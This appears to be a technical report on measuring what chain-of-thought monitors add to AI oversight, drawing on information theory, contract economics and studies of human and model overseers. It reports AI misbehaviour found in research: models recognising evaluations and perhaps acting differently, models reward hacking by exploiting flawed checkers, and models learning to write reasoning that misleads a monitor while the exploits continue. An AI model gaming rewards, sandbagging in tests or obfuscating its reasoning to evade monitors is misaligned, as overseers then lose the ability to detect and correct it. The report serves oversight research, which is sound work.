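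Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) show in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that the index is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even on a large independent test set. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* reports a simulation in which the index showed an improvement over the model that generated the data, although no information had been added. Net benefit and squared error do not reward badly fitted models in this way.

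The tables behind the index are more useful than the index itself. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends these tables when the risk categories are fixed in advance and matter for treatment, provided that someone checks whether the changes in category are accurate. For the audit example, such a table would show 484 actions moving above the 2% threshold, 14 of them bad, which is all the overseer needs to value $C$.

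### Test cases that don't match deployment

Real misbehaviour is too rare for most tests, so researchers stage it, often making half of the test cases bad. The information in $C$ depends heavily on the base rate. If half the actions are bad and the error rates are the same as in the audit example, $C$ adds 0.123 nats to $B$, over ten times the figure when 1% are bad. To correct for this, the overseer can weight each bad test case by 0.02 and each harmless one by 1.98, and convert the predicted probabilities to the deployment base rate. Net benefit is easier to correct because the base rate appears separately in its formula. *Decision curve analysis revisited* covers the equivalent problem in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many patients with the disease to include.

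Reweighting can't help if staged misbehaviour looks different from real misbehaviour. In a test, all the bad actions might be staged and all the harmless ones might come from ordinary use. A probe that responds to staging rather than misbehaviour, flagging 70% of staged actions and 5% of ordinary ones, would then have the same error rates as $C$, and the overseer would value it at 216. In deployment it would flag bad and harmless actions equally often and be worth nothing.

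In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes on activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same ability across 37 open models and attributed it mainly to instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) rather than size.

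Harmless test cases should therefore come from the same staged environments and the same models as the bad ones. Li and colleagues found that, among transcripts of real use, the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most natural. If the bad cases came from one model and the harmless ones from another, a channel could score well by recognising a writing style.

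A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Staged cases would then miss whatever the model does only when it believes it isn't being tested. It is unclear how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, not whether they behave differently when they do. It is safest to treat an estimate from staged cases as evidence about the misbehaviour that the researchers staged.

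### When the labels are wrong

When bad actions are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the estimates. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless actions bad. Among the 9,405 harmless actions that $B$ didn't flag, 94 get the wrong label, and $C$ flags about 5 of those. $C$ then appears to catch only 16% of the bad actions that $B$ missed, instead of 70%. But its apparent value rises from 216 to about 450, because each mislabelled action that $C$ flags counts as a prevented miss.

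Rechecking the actions labeled bad, of which there are only about 200, would remove most of these errors. Bad actions labeled harmless are harder to find. If reviewers overlook half of the bad actions, regardless of which monitor flagged them, the apparent value of $C$ falls to about −130, and rechecking the actions labeled bad would not correct this. The overseer can have a second reviewer recheck the actions that only $C$ flagged and that were labeled harmless, since those are the harmless labels that affect the result.

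Labelling errors that depend on $C$ distort the estimate most. If reviewers read the chain of thought before labelling an action, the label partly reflects what the chain of thought led them to believe. The channel will then seem to predict misbehaviour well even if it misled them. Reviewers should label actions without seeing $C$, or without seeing its flag if they need the underlying text to judge the agent's intent.

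### Judging a reported gain

Some faults are visible in the results themselves, or after one further test:

| What the overseer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The corrected information is negative | The table has too many cells for the data |
| $C$ adds more nats than $H(Y\mid B)$, or saves more than perfect knowledge would | The baseline is poor, or the base rates don't match |
| A copy of $C$ shuffled within levels of $B$ also improves the predictions | The baseline makes poor use of $B$ |
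| The gain vanishes when the baseline improves | $C$ mainly makes existing evidence easier to use |
| The gain vanishes when all cases come from the same environments | $C$ detects where the cases came from |
| Leaving out one run or one scenario removes the gain | A few cases produced the result |

In the audit example, the limits for the second row are 0.0375 nats and 1,475.

A credible report describes what $B$ contained, which decision the overseer was making and how harmful each error would be. It also gives the number of bad cases, where they came from, how reviewers labelled them, and the base rate expected in deployment. For probabilistic predictions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with its decision curve, and the distribution of predicted probabilities for each outcome. The overseer also needs an interval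 for the difference in performance between the two predictors. Separate intervals are a poor substitute because the same cases are hard for both predictors, so their losses tend to rise and fall together.

AI developers have begun to publish gains of this sort. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that they report how well monitors perform with the agent's actions alone, with its reasoning alone, and with everything. Developers would give results for each threat scenario, including any in which the reasoning made detection worse. At least one scenario would involve biased reasoning that could mislead the monitor. When reporting detection rates, developers would also explain how the tested monitoring differs from the version in use.

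Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against five indicators of whether chains of thought remain useful for monitoring. The only indicator that all three disclosed in full was the gain from giving monitors the reasoning. OpenAI was the first to include it in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The figures are hard to compare because the developers used different tasks, conditions and metrics. They also go out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models.

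The proposal deliberately lets developers choose the metric, so that methods can improve and a fixed test doesn't become a target. A developer could therefore comply by reporting an average score that no overseer can convert into a value. Reporting eight counts per scenario would fix this. For bad and harmless cases separately, the developer would report how many the monitor flagged both with and without the reasoning added to the actions, only without it, only with it, and neither time. A reader could then calculate the interval and the value for any base rate and any penalty for a miss.

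## Checking that the overseer can use the extra signal

A predictor fitted to labelled data learns how to combine channels $B$ and $C$, but a human reviewer or a monitoring model often has to combine them by judgement. Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts applies only to overseers who update correctly, which requires knowing how reliable each channel is and how the channels' errors are related. An overseer who misjudges either can do worse with $C$ than without it.

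### The penalty for misuse

Amin and colleagues separate what a channel offers from what its user loses by misreading it. Suppose the overseer forecasts misbehaviour under log loss and makes correct forecasts when only $B$ is available. Let $q$ be the correct probability given both channels and $\hat q$ the one the overseer states. Then

$$\text{realised benefit} = V(C|B) - \mathbb{E}\big[D(q\,\|\,\hat q)\big].$$

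The last term, the excess log loss of the stated forecasts, is the penalty for misuse. The channel does harm whenever this penalty exceeds the marginal value. For squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between the two probabilities. If the overseer chooses between fixed actions, such as blocking and allowing, the penalty is the loss under the overseer's rule minus the loss under the best rule, and it needn't be related to any distance between beliefs.

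A high marginal value can come with a high penalty, as in one case from Amin and colleagues' proof that marginal value can be any multiple of standalone value. The label is a fair coin flip, and $C$ reports it correctly except when a random scrambler reverses the report, which happens 40% of the time. $B$ records only whether the scrambler acted. Alone, $C$ provides 0.020 nats and $B$ provides nothing, but together they determine the label, so $C$ adds 0.693 nats to $B$, about 34 times what it provides alone. An overseer who treats the channels as independent evidence would ignore $B$ and gain only the 0.020 nats. For multiples below one, the proof uses a $B$ that contains $C$'s report in some share of cases and nothing in the rest.

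### Counting the same evidence twice

For the earlier overseer who has to block actions instead of auditing them, a needless block is as bad as a miss, so the threshold for blocking is a 50% probability of misbehaviour. A flag from $B$ has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises that probability from 1% to only 13.9%. With $B$ alone, the overseer therefore blocks nothing and misses all 100 bad actions.

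Now add a channel $C$ that merely copies $B$. The correct probability after two flags is still 13.9%. But an overseer who takes them for independent evidence multiplies the odds by 16 twice:

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 16\times 16 \approx 2.59,$$

which is a probability of 72%. The overseer now blocks all 575 flagged actions, of which 80 are bad and 495 are harmless. The loss rises from 100 to 515, although $C$ contains no new information.

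The overseer's formula would have been right for the original second monitor, whose errors were independent of $B$'s. Here is what the same formula does in three cases:

| Relation of $C$ to $B$ | Belief after two flags | Correct probability | Loss with $B$ | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 69% | 69% | 100 | 69 |
| Shared mistakes | 69% | 14.5% | 100 | 432 |
| Exact copy | 72% | 13.9% | 100 | 515 |

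The overseer can't determine by testing $C$ alone whether the formula will save 31, as in the first row, or lose 332, as in the second.

The overseer with the copied channel also forecasts badly. Its log loss rises from 0.0375 to 0.0817 nats per action, which is worse than ignoring both monitors and always forecasting 1% (0.0560 nats). The same mistake would be harmless in the audit example, because the threshold there is 2% and the overseer audits flagged actions whether the probability is 13.9% or 72%.

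### How much overlap is too much

Amin and colleagues study an overseer who makes this mistake when the evidence only partly overlaps. In their model, the overseer estimates an unknown quantity, and its loss is the squared error. $B$ and $C$ each average some of many small, equally reliable cues, and a channel's precision (one over its error variance) is proportional to the number of cues it uses. The *overlap coefficient* $\lambda$ is the share of $C$'s cues that $B$ already contains.

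An ideal overseer removes the shared cues from $C$ and uses what remains. One who treats the channels as independent counts the shared cues twice and has an expected loss of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_C}{T^2}, \qquad T = \tau_0+\tau_B+\tau_C,$$

where $\tau_B$ and $\tau_C$ are the precisions of the channels and $\tau_0$ is the precision of what the overseer knew beforehand. The first fraction would be the whole loss if the channels really were independent. With $\tau_0=\tau_B=1$ and two thirds of $C$'s cues already in $B$, the losses are:

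| Precision of $C$ | $B$ alone | $C$ alone | Both, read ideally | Both, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.449 |

In this intermediate regime, a weak $C$ does harm because double counting hurts the overseer more than the few new cues help. The overseer does best with both channels when the precision of $C$ is between 0.67 and 1.11. Above 1.11, it would do better to act on $C$ alone.

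When overlap is low, meaning $\lambda$ is below one half, most of $C$'s cues are new and adding it to $B$ helps at any precision, though a strong enough $C$ still does better alone. The high regime begins at

$$\bar\lambda = \frac12 + \frac{\tau_B}{2(\tau_0+\tau_B)},$$

which is 0.75 here. Above this level, giving the overseer both channels is never the best arrangement. The better policy is to rely on $B$ until $C$ becomes more precise, and then to switch to $C$.

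These cut-offs assume normal errors and squared loss, and they don't carry over to yes-or-no flags. Amin and colleagues show that $\lambda$ stays roughly constant as an AI system improves, provided it keeps drawing cues from the same pool. This suggests that a better AI system reading the same log would make $C$ more precise but no less redundant, whereas a new kind of evidence could reduce the overlap. This more general point probably does apply to yes-or-no flags.

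### Do people make this mistake?

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this directly by paying participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. One group saw the four numbers separately. The other group saw the 12 and three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other numbers, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew how the reports were calculated and could have recovered the original numbers. Averaging the numbers they saw gives 9.88, because it gives the 12 far too much weight.

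On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap, the median participant in the second group scored 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the first. With tripled payments, the median was still 0.65, and Enke and Zimmermann found no improvement over the ten rounds. Participants differed widely. In a model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to correct and the rest neglected most of the overlap. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, so the mistake isn't inevitable.

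Professionals make this mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI system outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own reports reached 0.88, so there was something to gain from using both.

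Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI system's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI system didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI system's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray. Giving evidence too little weight can't make matters worse by itself. The belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes should have changed. Neglecting the overlap is more dangerous because it can move the belief in the wrong direction.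 Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI system predicts 30% from the same image. If the disease is usually much rarer than that, a radiologist who ignores the overlap will treat the 30% as further evidence for it. But 30% is low for an image this suspicious, so it should reassure the radiologist. Consistent with this, when the AI system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them.

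### Do explanations help people use AI advice?

Explaining a prediction may not stop people from misusing it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They found no significant difference in performance between experiments that gave people explanations and those that didn't, or between those that did and didn't show the AI system's confidence. Haag (2025) found something similar in a meta-analysis of classification tasks. People did better with explained AI support than with no AI support, but the explanations were not the decisive reason.

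On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system judged 73% of hotel reviews correctly, people about 55%, and people with its help about 69%. On bird photographs, the AI system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the advice. This is not encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer usually gets a new channel for the cases that are hard to judge unaided.

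Results varied widely between experiments, so a null average doesn't mean explanations never help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations without this feedback, humans and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 above, but that estimate rests on 24 effects and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

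### AI monitors can misuse evidence too

A language model that reads both a log and a chain of thought also has to decide how much to rely on each. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compared five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task. On tasks where agents could cheat to earn a high score, the agent's reasoning sometimes misled the monitor, so more context made its judgements worse.

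The best strategy on average was blind debate, in which the judge sees only two debaters' arguments and not the agent's record. The debaters draw their arguments largely from the record, so the advantage must come mainly from a smaller penalty for misuse. The advantage also depended on the judge. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, while GPT-5 did well enough by reading the record directly, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini gained little from any strategy. An overseer who upgrades the monitoring model should therefore retest any channel that hurt the old model's performance.

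Even a monitor that ranks cases well can mislead an overseer who takes its scores at face value. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) asked 16 models to score 2,904 records of coding agents for severity, from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into real sessions. In one case, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, while Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. An overseer who reviews everything scored 7 or above would review both cases when using GPT-5.5 and neither when using Opus 4.8.

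Opus 4.8 was the best single model at ranking the records, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Its correlation with Claude Sonnet 5 was even higher, at 0.93. Errors were also similar within some model families, with correlations as high as 0.78 among Claude models. An overseer who sees high scores from two such monitors could easily count the same evidence twice.

Apollo Research found that averaging different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition cancels a model's random errors but not its general leniency or severity. The best combinations all mixed providers. Jha found no detectable benefit from mixing model families, but the two results may be compatible because Jha measured ranking, and a uniformly lenient monitor can still rank perfectly. In Apollo Research's data, the best pair raised the rank correlation only from 0.90 to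 0.91, and the researchers chose that pair using the same records they scored it on. The reference scores also came from language models, so part of a monitor's apparent accuracy may be agreement with other models' tendencies. The researchers checked 100 reference scores by hand and disagreed with one.

### Learning the combination from joint data

The most direct way to avoid double counting is to check how often the action was bad in cases that both channels have judged. This can take very few labels. Of 20 actions that both monitors flagged, about 14 will be bad if the monitors' errors are independent, and about 3 if they share mistakes as in the table above. With more possible scores or more channels, each combination of scores is rarer, so the overseer needs a fitted model instead of a count.

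The radiologists' results suggest using a formula fitted to past cases to combine the two signals. Each radiologist would report a probability before seeing the AI system's, and the formula would merge them. The combination with an AUROC of 0.88 worked this way, although that score was measured on the same cases used to fit the formula. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may change their reports once they know a formula will adjust them. The formula also needs refitting when either channel changes, because a new version of a monitor may share more of its errors with the other channel.

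Recalibration is simpler. It replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency of misbehaviour at that probability. This can correct a monitor that is always too severe, but recalibrating each channel separately doesn't prevent double counting. In the copied-flag example, each flag correctly indicates a 13.9% probability of misbehaviour, but the overseer counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 72%. The overseer has to recalibrate the final judgement, which would turn the 72% back into 13.9%. Even then, recalibration can't distinguish between cases that received the same probability. If some double flags come from independent monitors and others from copies, both groups are assigned the average frequency of misbehaviour across them.

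Telling people about the overlap can also help. Enke and Zimmermann found that drawing participants' attention to it and to the underlying independent signals had large effects on their answers. In an oversight interface, this might mean labelling a second flag "based on the same log" or showing only what $C$ adds. Amin and colleagues similarly suggest training the channel to predict what its user misses.

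### Withholding a channel

If the penalty for misuse remains larger than the marginal value, the overseer is better off without $C$, though it needn't be withheld in every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases given how radiologists actually behaved. Under that division, most cases went either to a radiologist without the AI system's predictions or to the AI system alone. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the predictions.

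Withholding the channel gives up whatever it could have added, and a policy based on averages may be wrong for a particular reviewer. For example, about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI system's help. A summary is a compromise, but it may leave out an important detail. In blind debate, the judge can't check the arguments against the record.

### A trial with and without the channel

None of these calculations shows what a particular overseer will do with $C$. To find out, one can randomly assign cases to be reviewed with or without $C$ and compare the losses from the resulting decisions. The difference is what Guo and colleagues call the channel's behavioural value. The trial should use the reviewers, time limits and instructions used in real reviews.

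Reviewers differ so much that comparing separate groups requires many of them. Agarwal and colleagues instead had each radiologist work under all four conditions in random order. In one version, radiologists saw the same patients again under each condition, at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember earlier predictions. In another, they judged each case first without the AI system and then with it, which is quicker but doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of looking twice.

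A trial needs far fewer actions to detect serious harm than to confirm a modest benefit. In the blocking example, if someone eventually establishes the truth about every action, a trial with an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would need fewer than 400 actions in each arm to detect the loss of 332 per 10,000 from shared mistakes. It would need about 13,000 in each arm to confirm the saving of 31 per 10,000 from independent monitors.

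The result is most useful alongside an estimate of $V(C|B)$ from joint data. If correct use of $C$ could save 31 but the trial shows a loss, better instructions or a fitted formula may be worth trying. If even correct use could save almost nothing, training the reviewers to use $C$ would be wasted effort, unless they also misread $B$ and $C$ helps them with that.

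## Allowing for a system that adapts to the channel

So far, the overseer has labelled a batch of actions, calculated what $C$ would have added, and assumed that later actions will follow the same pattern. But $I(Y;C|B)$ depends on how often the system misbehaves, what form the misbehaviour takes and what the system writes as it works. Any of these can change once $C$ is in use, because the system has information about $C$ or because training rewards behaviour that gets past $C$.

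$C$ can then do more than detect misbehaviour that $B$ misses. It may deter misbehaviour, which leaves less to detect, or it may become uninformative because the system changes what $C$ picks up. Suppose that in the audit example the overseer audits every action that either monitor flags:

| After adding $C$ | Bad actions | Share that $C$ flags | Total loss | Change from $B$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
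| Behaviour stays the same | 100 | 70% | 1,359 | −216 |
| Misbehaviour halves | 50 | 70% | 1,167 | −408 |
| Misbehaviour continues but evades $C$ | 100 | 5% | 1,996 | +421 |

In the second row, measuring $C$ again would be misleading. Only 7 of the 480 actions that $C$ alone flags are now bad, so auditing them costs 480 and prevents losses of 350. An overseer who looked only at these figures would stop the audits, and the misbehaviour might come back.

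Let $\ell_0$ be the lowest achievable loss under the old behaviour and $\ell_1$ the lowest under the new. The total gain from adding $C$ is

$$\ell_0(B)-\ell_1(B,C) = \big[\ell_0(B)-\ell_1(B)\big] + V_1(C|B).$$

The last term is the marginal value of $C$ under the new behaviour, and the earlier ceilings apply to it. The bracket is the gain from the change in behaviour itself. It can be negative, and no ceiling based on $I(Y;C|B)$ applies to it. If adapting to $C$ also makes the system harder for $B$ to catch, each bad action that $B$ no longer catches reduces the total by 49, so five such misses would outweigh the original 216.

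### Holmström's informativeness principle

Economists have studied deterrence mainly through contracts. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considered an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and can only tie pay to imperfect signals of effort. He asked when an additional signal allows a better contract.

Suppose a worker's utility is the square root of her pay, working carefully lowers it by 3 units, and she could get 17 units elsewhere. If the employer could see whether she was careful, a fixed wage of 400 for careful work would be enough. But the employer sees only the result of an inspection, which careful work passes 80% of the time and careless work 50% of the time. The cheapest contract that makes care worthwhile pays 484 for a pass and 144 for a fail. It costs 416 on average, and the extra 16 compensates the worker for the risk of failing despite being careful.

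A second, independent inspection with the same accuracy lowers the average cost to about 406. A second inspection that always repeats the first verdict saves nothing. If careful work passes the second inspection 51% of the time and careless work 50%, there is still a saving, of about 0.02. With this utility function, the cost of the risk is

$$\frac{3^2}{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_s \frac{\big(f_H(s)-f_L(s)\big)^2}{f_H(s)},$$

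where $f_H(s)$ and $f_L(s)$ are the probabilities of the signals $s$ after careful and careless work. Any signal that makes the two cases easier to tell apart raises $\chi^2$ and lowers the cost.

Holmström's general result is that an additional signal $C$ improves the contract exactly when the existing signals $B$ are not a *sufficient statistic* for the action $a$. They are sufficient if

$$f(b,c|a)=h(b|a)\,g(c|b),$$

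which means that once $B$ is known, the action has no further effect on $C$. This is the condition $I(Y;C|B)=0$ with the action in place of the label.

One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs before it fails. If a part he isn't responsible for can also fail, finding out which part failed improves the contract. He then gets more pay for the same running time when the failure wasn't in his part. By contrast, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes insurance against burglary where precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it causes. The break-in then contains all the relevant information, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge a deductible after any break-in and ignore the size of the loss.

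Because the contract works, the employer already knows that the worker will be careful. As Holmström points out, she has nothing left to infer when the signals arrive, although her payments look as if she were inferring from them whether the worker was careful. In this report's terms, $Y$ no longer varies, so $I(Y;C|B)$ is zero under the resulting behaviour, yet the second inspection saves nearly 10. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a channel is useless because it no longer provides information.

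### The conditions behind the principle

The worker must dislike both risk and the effort of taking care, and the employer must commit to the contract before the work starts. Both must agree on how likely each signal is after each action. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring has no value if the worker is risk-neutral or if the payoff fully reveals the action. An employer can give a risk-neutral worker the whole value of the output in return for a fixed fee, which gives her a full incentive to be careful.

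The employer must also be free to adjust pay by small amounts. This is why even a very noisy signal has some value here, while a little information was often worth nothing in the audit example. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not improve contracts that have to take a restricted form. An overseer who can only audit or not audit is restricted in this way.

Holmström's proof also relies on a shortcut that checks only whether the worker would gain from a small change in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that his condition may fail when that shortcut is invalid. It gives a stronger condition, called global informativeness, under which a signal has positive value except in knife-edge cases.

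The principle establishes that a signal has value, but not how much value it has or how often the overseer has to check. Holmström observes that if a check reveals the action exactly and the penalty can be very high, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough to deter.

### Where the comparison with training holds

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning set a reward in advance, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. The reward plays the role of pay, and the part of the principle that rules signals out also applies here. If $C$ is a noisy copy of $B$, a developer who already uses $B$ well can't improve the system's incentives by also rewarding it on $C$.

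The comparison is weaker in other respects. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the system resembles a worker who is indifferent to risk. Harris and Raviv's result implies that monitoring such a worker is pointless if the employer can measure the full value of the output, but developers usually can't. A coding system, for example, may be rewarded for passing tests rather than for writing correct code. A monitor can bring the reward closer to what the developer wants, even though reducing the system's risk has no benefit.

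A more serious difference is that the principle assumes a fixed link between action and signal, whereas a model that writes its own chain of thought can change the signal without changing the action. Holmström's lecture covers a version of this problem in which measured performance is the sum of real work and manipulation. The employer should then reward measured performance less strongly than if manipulation were impossible. If manipulation costs the worker as much as real work, and both costs rise with the square of the amount, the best reward is half as strong as it would be without manipulation. If manipulation costs nine times as much, the best reward is 90% as strong.

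A penalty can deter a deployed model with fixed weights only if the model detects the monitor and changes its behaviour in response, or if developers later retrain it on the monitor's verdicts.

### Why it can hurt to be known to have information

Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts assumes that gathering evidence doesn't affect the facts, but it often does when people respond to one another. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to its owner, and a buyer would value it 20% more. If neither knows which value is right, the painting is worth 50 on average to the owner and 60 to the buyer. They trade at 55, and each gains 5 on average.

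Now suppose the owner has the painting appraised in private and the buyer knows that she has. At any price below 100, she would sell only a worthless painting. At 100 or more, he wouldn't buy, because the painting is worth only 60 to him on average. So they don't trade, and the owner loses her gain of 5. If the buyer hadn't known about the appraisal, she could have sold a worthless painting for 55 and kept a valuable one, which would have left her with 77.5 on average instead of 55. The appraisal harms her only because the buyer responds to it.

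An overseer loses in a similar way if the system's response to $C$ makes $B$ less informative. For example, a model might write less openly everywhere because one monitor reads its reasoning.

### Training with and without pressure on the reasoning

Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward. On a coding task, a program earned the reward by passing two tests the model could see, and a hidden third test checked whether the solution was general. On hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. On a formalisation task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if it was trivial and had lost the original meaning.

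The models had 7 billion parameters. A separate monitor model of the same size read the prompt and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was exploiting the flaw. In some runs, the developer's reward also included a bonus when the monitor found nothing wrong. A third set of runs added a further reward for informative reasoning, described below.

| Task | Reward | Information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Exploits the flaw | Correct |
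|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Task only | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Formalisation | Task only | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
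| | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| | Task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |

Training on the task reward alone did not penalise the models for revealing what they were thinking. Even so, the mutual information between reasoning and output fell during training on mathematics and formalisation, and so did the monitor's accuracy. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. An overseer can therefore lose a channel without training against it.

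Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's final accuracy on all three tasks. Anwar and colleagues report that the information also fell further on all three, but their final figures show this only for mathematics.

In the coding runs, the monitor at first deterred the model, which exploited the flaw less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. The model then learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and went back to exploiting the flaw. A trial that ended at step 400 would have shown only the deterrence.

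### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding the model when its reasoning was informative about its output. For each prompt $b$, the model produces 16 chains of thought $c_1,\dots,c_{16}$, each followed by an output. The estimate for output $o_i$ is

$$\hat I_i=\log p(o_i|b,c_i)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}p(o_i|b,c_k).$$

This term is high when the output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the other chains of thought. Computing it requires no human labels for the outputs and doesn't use the monitor's verdict.

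The estimate can't exceed $\ln 16$, about 2.77 nats, even if a chain of thought and an output share 50 nats of information. This is because the output's own chain of thought is one of the 16 in the average, so the average is at least a sixteenth of the first probability. The training then divides the estimate by the output's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For an output of 100 tokens, the maximum is 0.028 nats per token, so the 0.030 on coding may be close to the maximum for short programs. True mutual information can't be negative, but two of the averages for mathematics are, so these figures are only rough estimates.

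With this reward added, exploitation fell to 12% on coding and 1% on mathematics. The model's programs were correct 71% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers trained it directly on all three tests. This suggests the information reward mostly changed what the model did.

It's less clear how much the reward helped the monitor detect misbehaviour. On coding, the monitor was right 89% of the time, but exploitation had fallen to 12%, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right about 88% of the time. On mathematics, such a monitor would have scored about 99%, while the real one scored 94%. In the coding runs with the task reward alone, almost every output was bad, so the monitor's 92% accuracy was no better than flagging everything.

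The effect was weaker on formalisation, where exploitation fell only to 26% and the monitor was right about half the time. Results were similar with another model, Gemma-4-12B, at 18% exploitation and 51% accuracy. On this task, the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy had little connection to begin with. For about half the outputs, the chain of thought contained the complete final translation, usually as a draft. The monitor must have found these outputs easy to predict, so its main problem was probably judging whether a translation was faithful. This is elicitation error, which a more informative chain of thought can't remove.

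A model could also raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning, but copying doesn't explain the monitor's results. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on every task. In a separate test, the researchers told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, what the evaluator rewarded. The share of its chains of thought that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases.

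A deeper weakness appeared in a test on simple equations, where the reward favoured right answers that the monitor expected to be wrong. With the information reward added, a 3-billion-parameter model stopped misleading the monitor in one of five runs and partly stopped in three. In the fifth, it failed at the task and wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't interpret, yet that run had by far the highest information estimate.

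The estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it includes information that only that model can extract. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, such as the monitor's, but expect this to make the training harder. An estimate based on the monitor's probabilities would better reflect the information an overseer can use.

### Training the least informative cases

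Chains of thought can be informative on average even if a few reveal nothing, and those few may matter most. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which shares three authors with the previous study, therefore focuses on the least informative 75% of chains of thought for each prompt. It caps the information reward at the 75th percentile, so making a chain of thought above that level more informative doesn't increase the reward.

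The method also limits how much the model can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought, because otherwise the model could make its reasoning more informative by giving familiar phrases private meanings. The method is a separate stage of training that uses no task reward, labels or feedback from a monitor.

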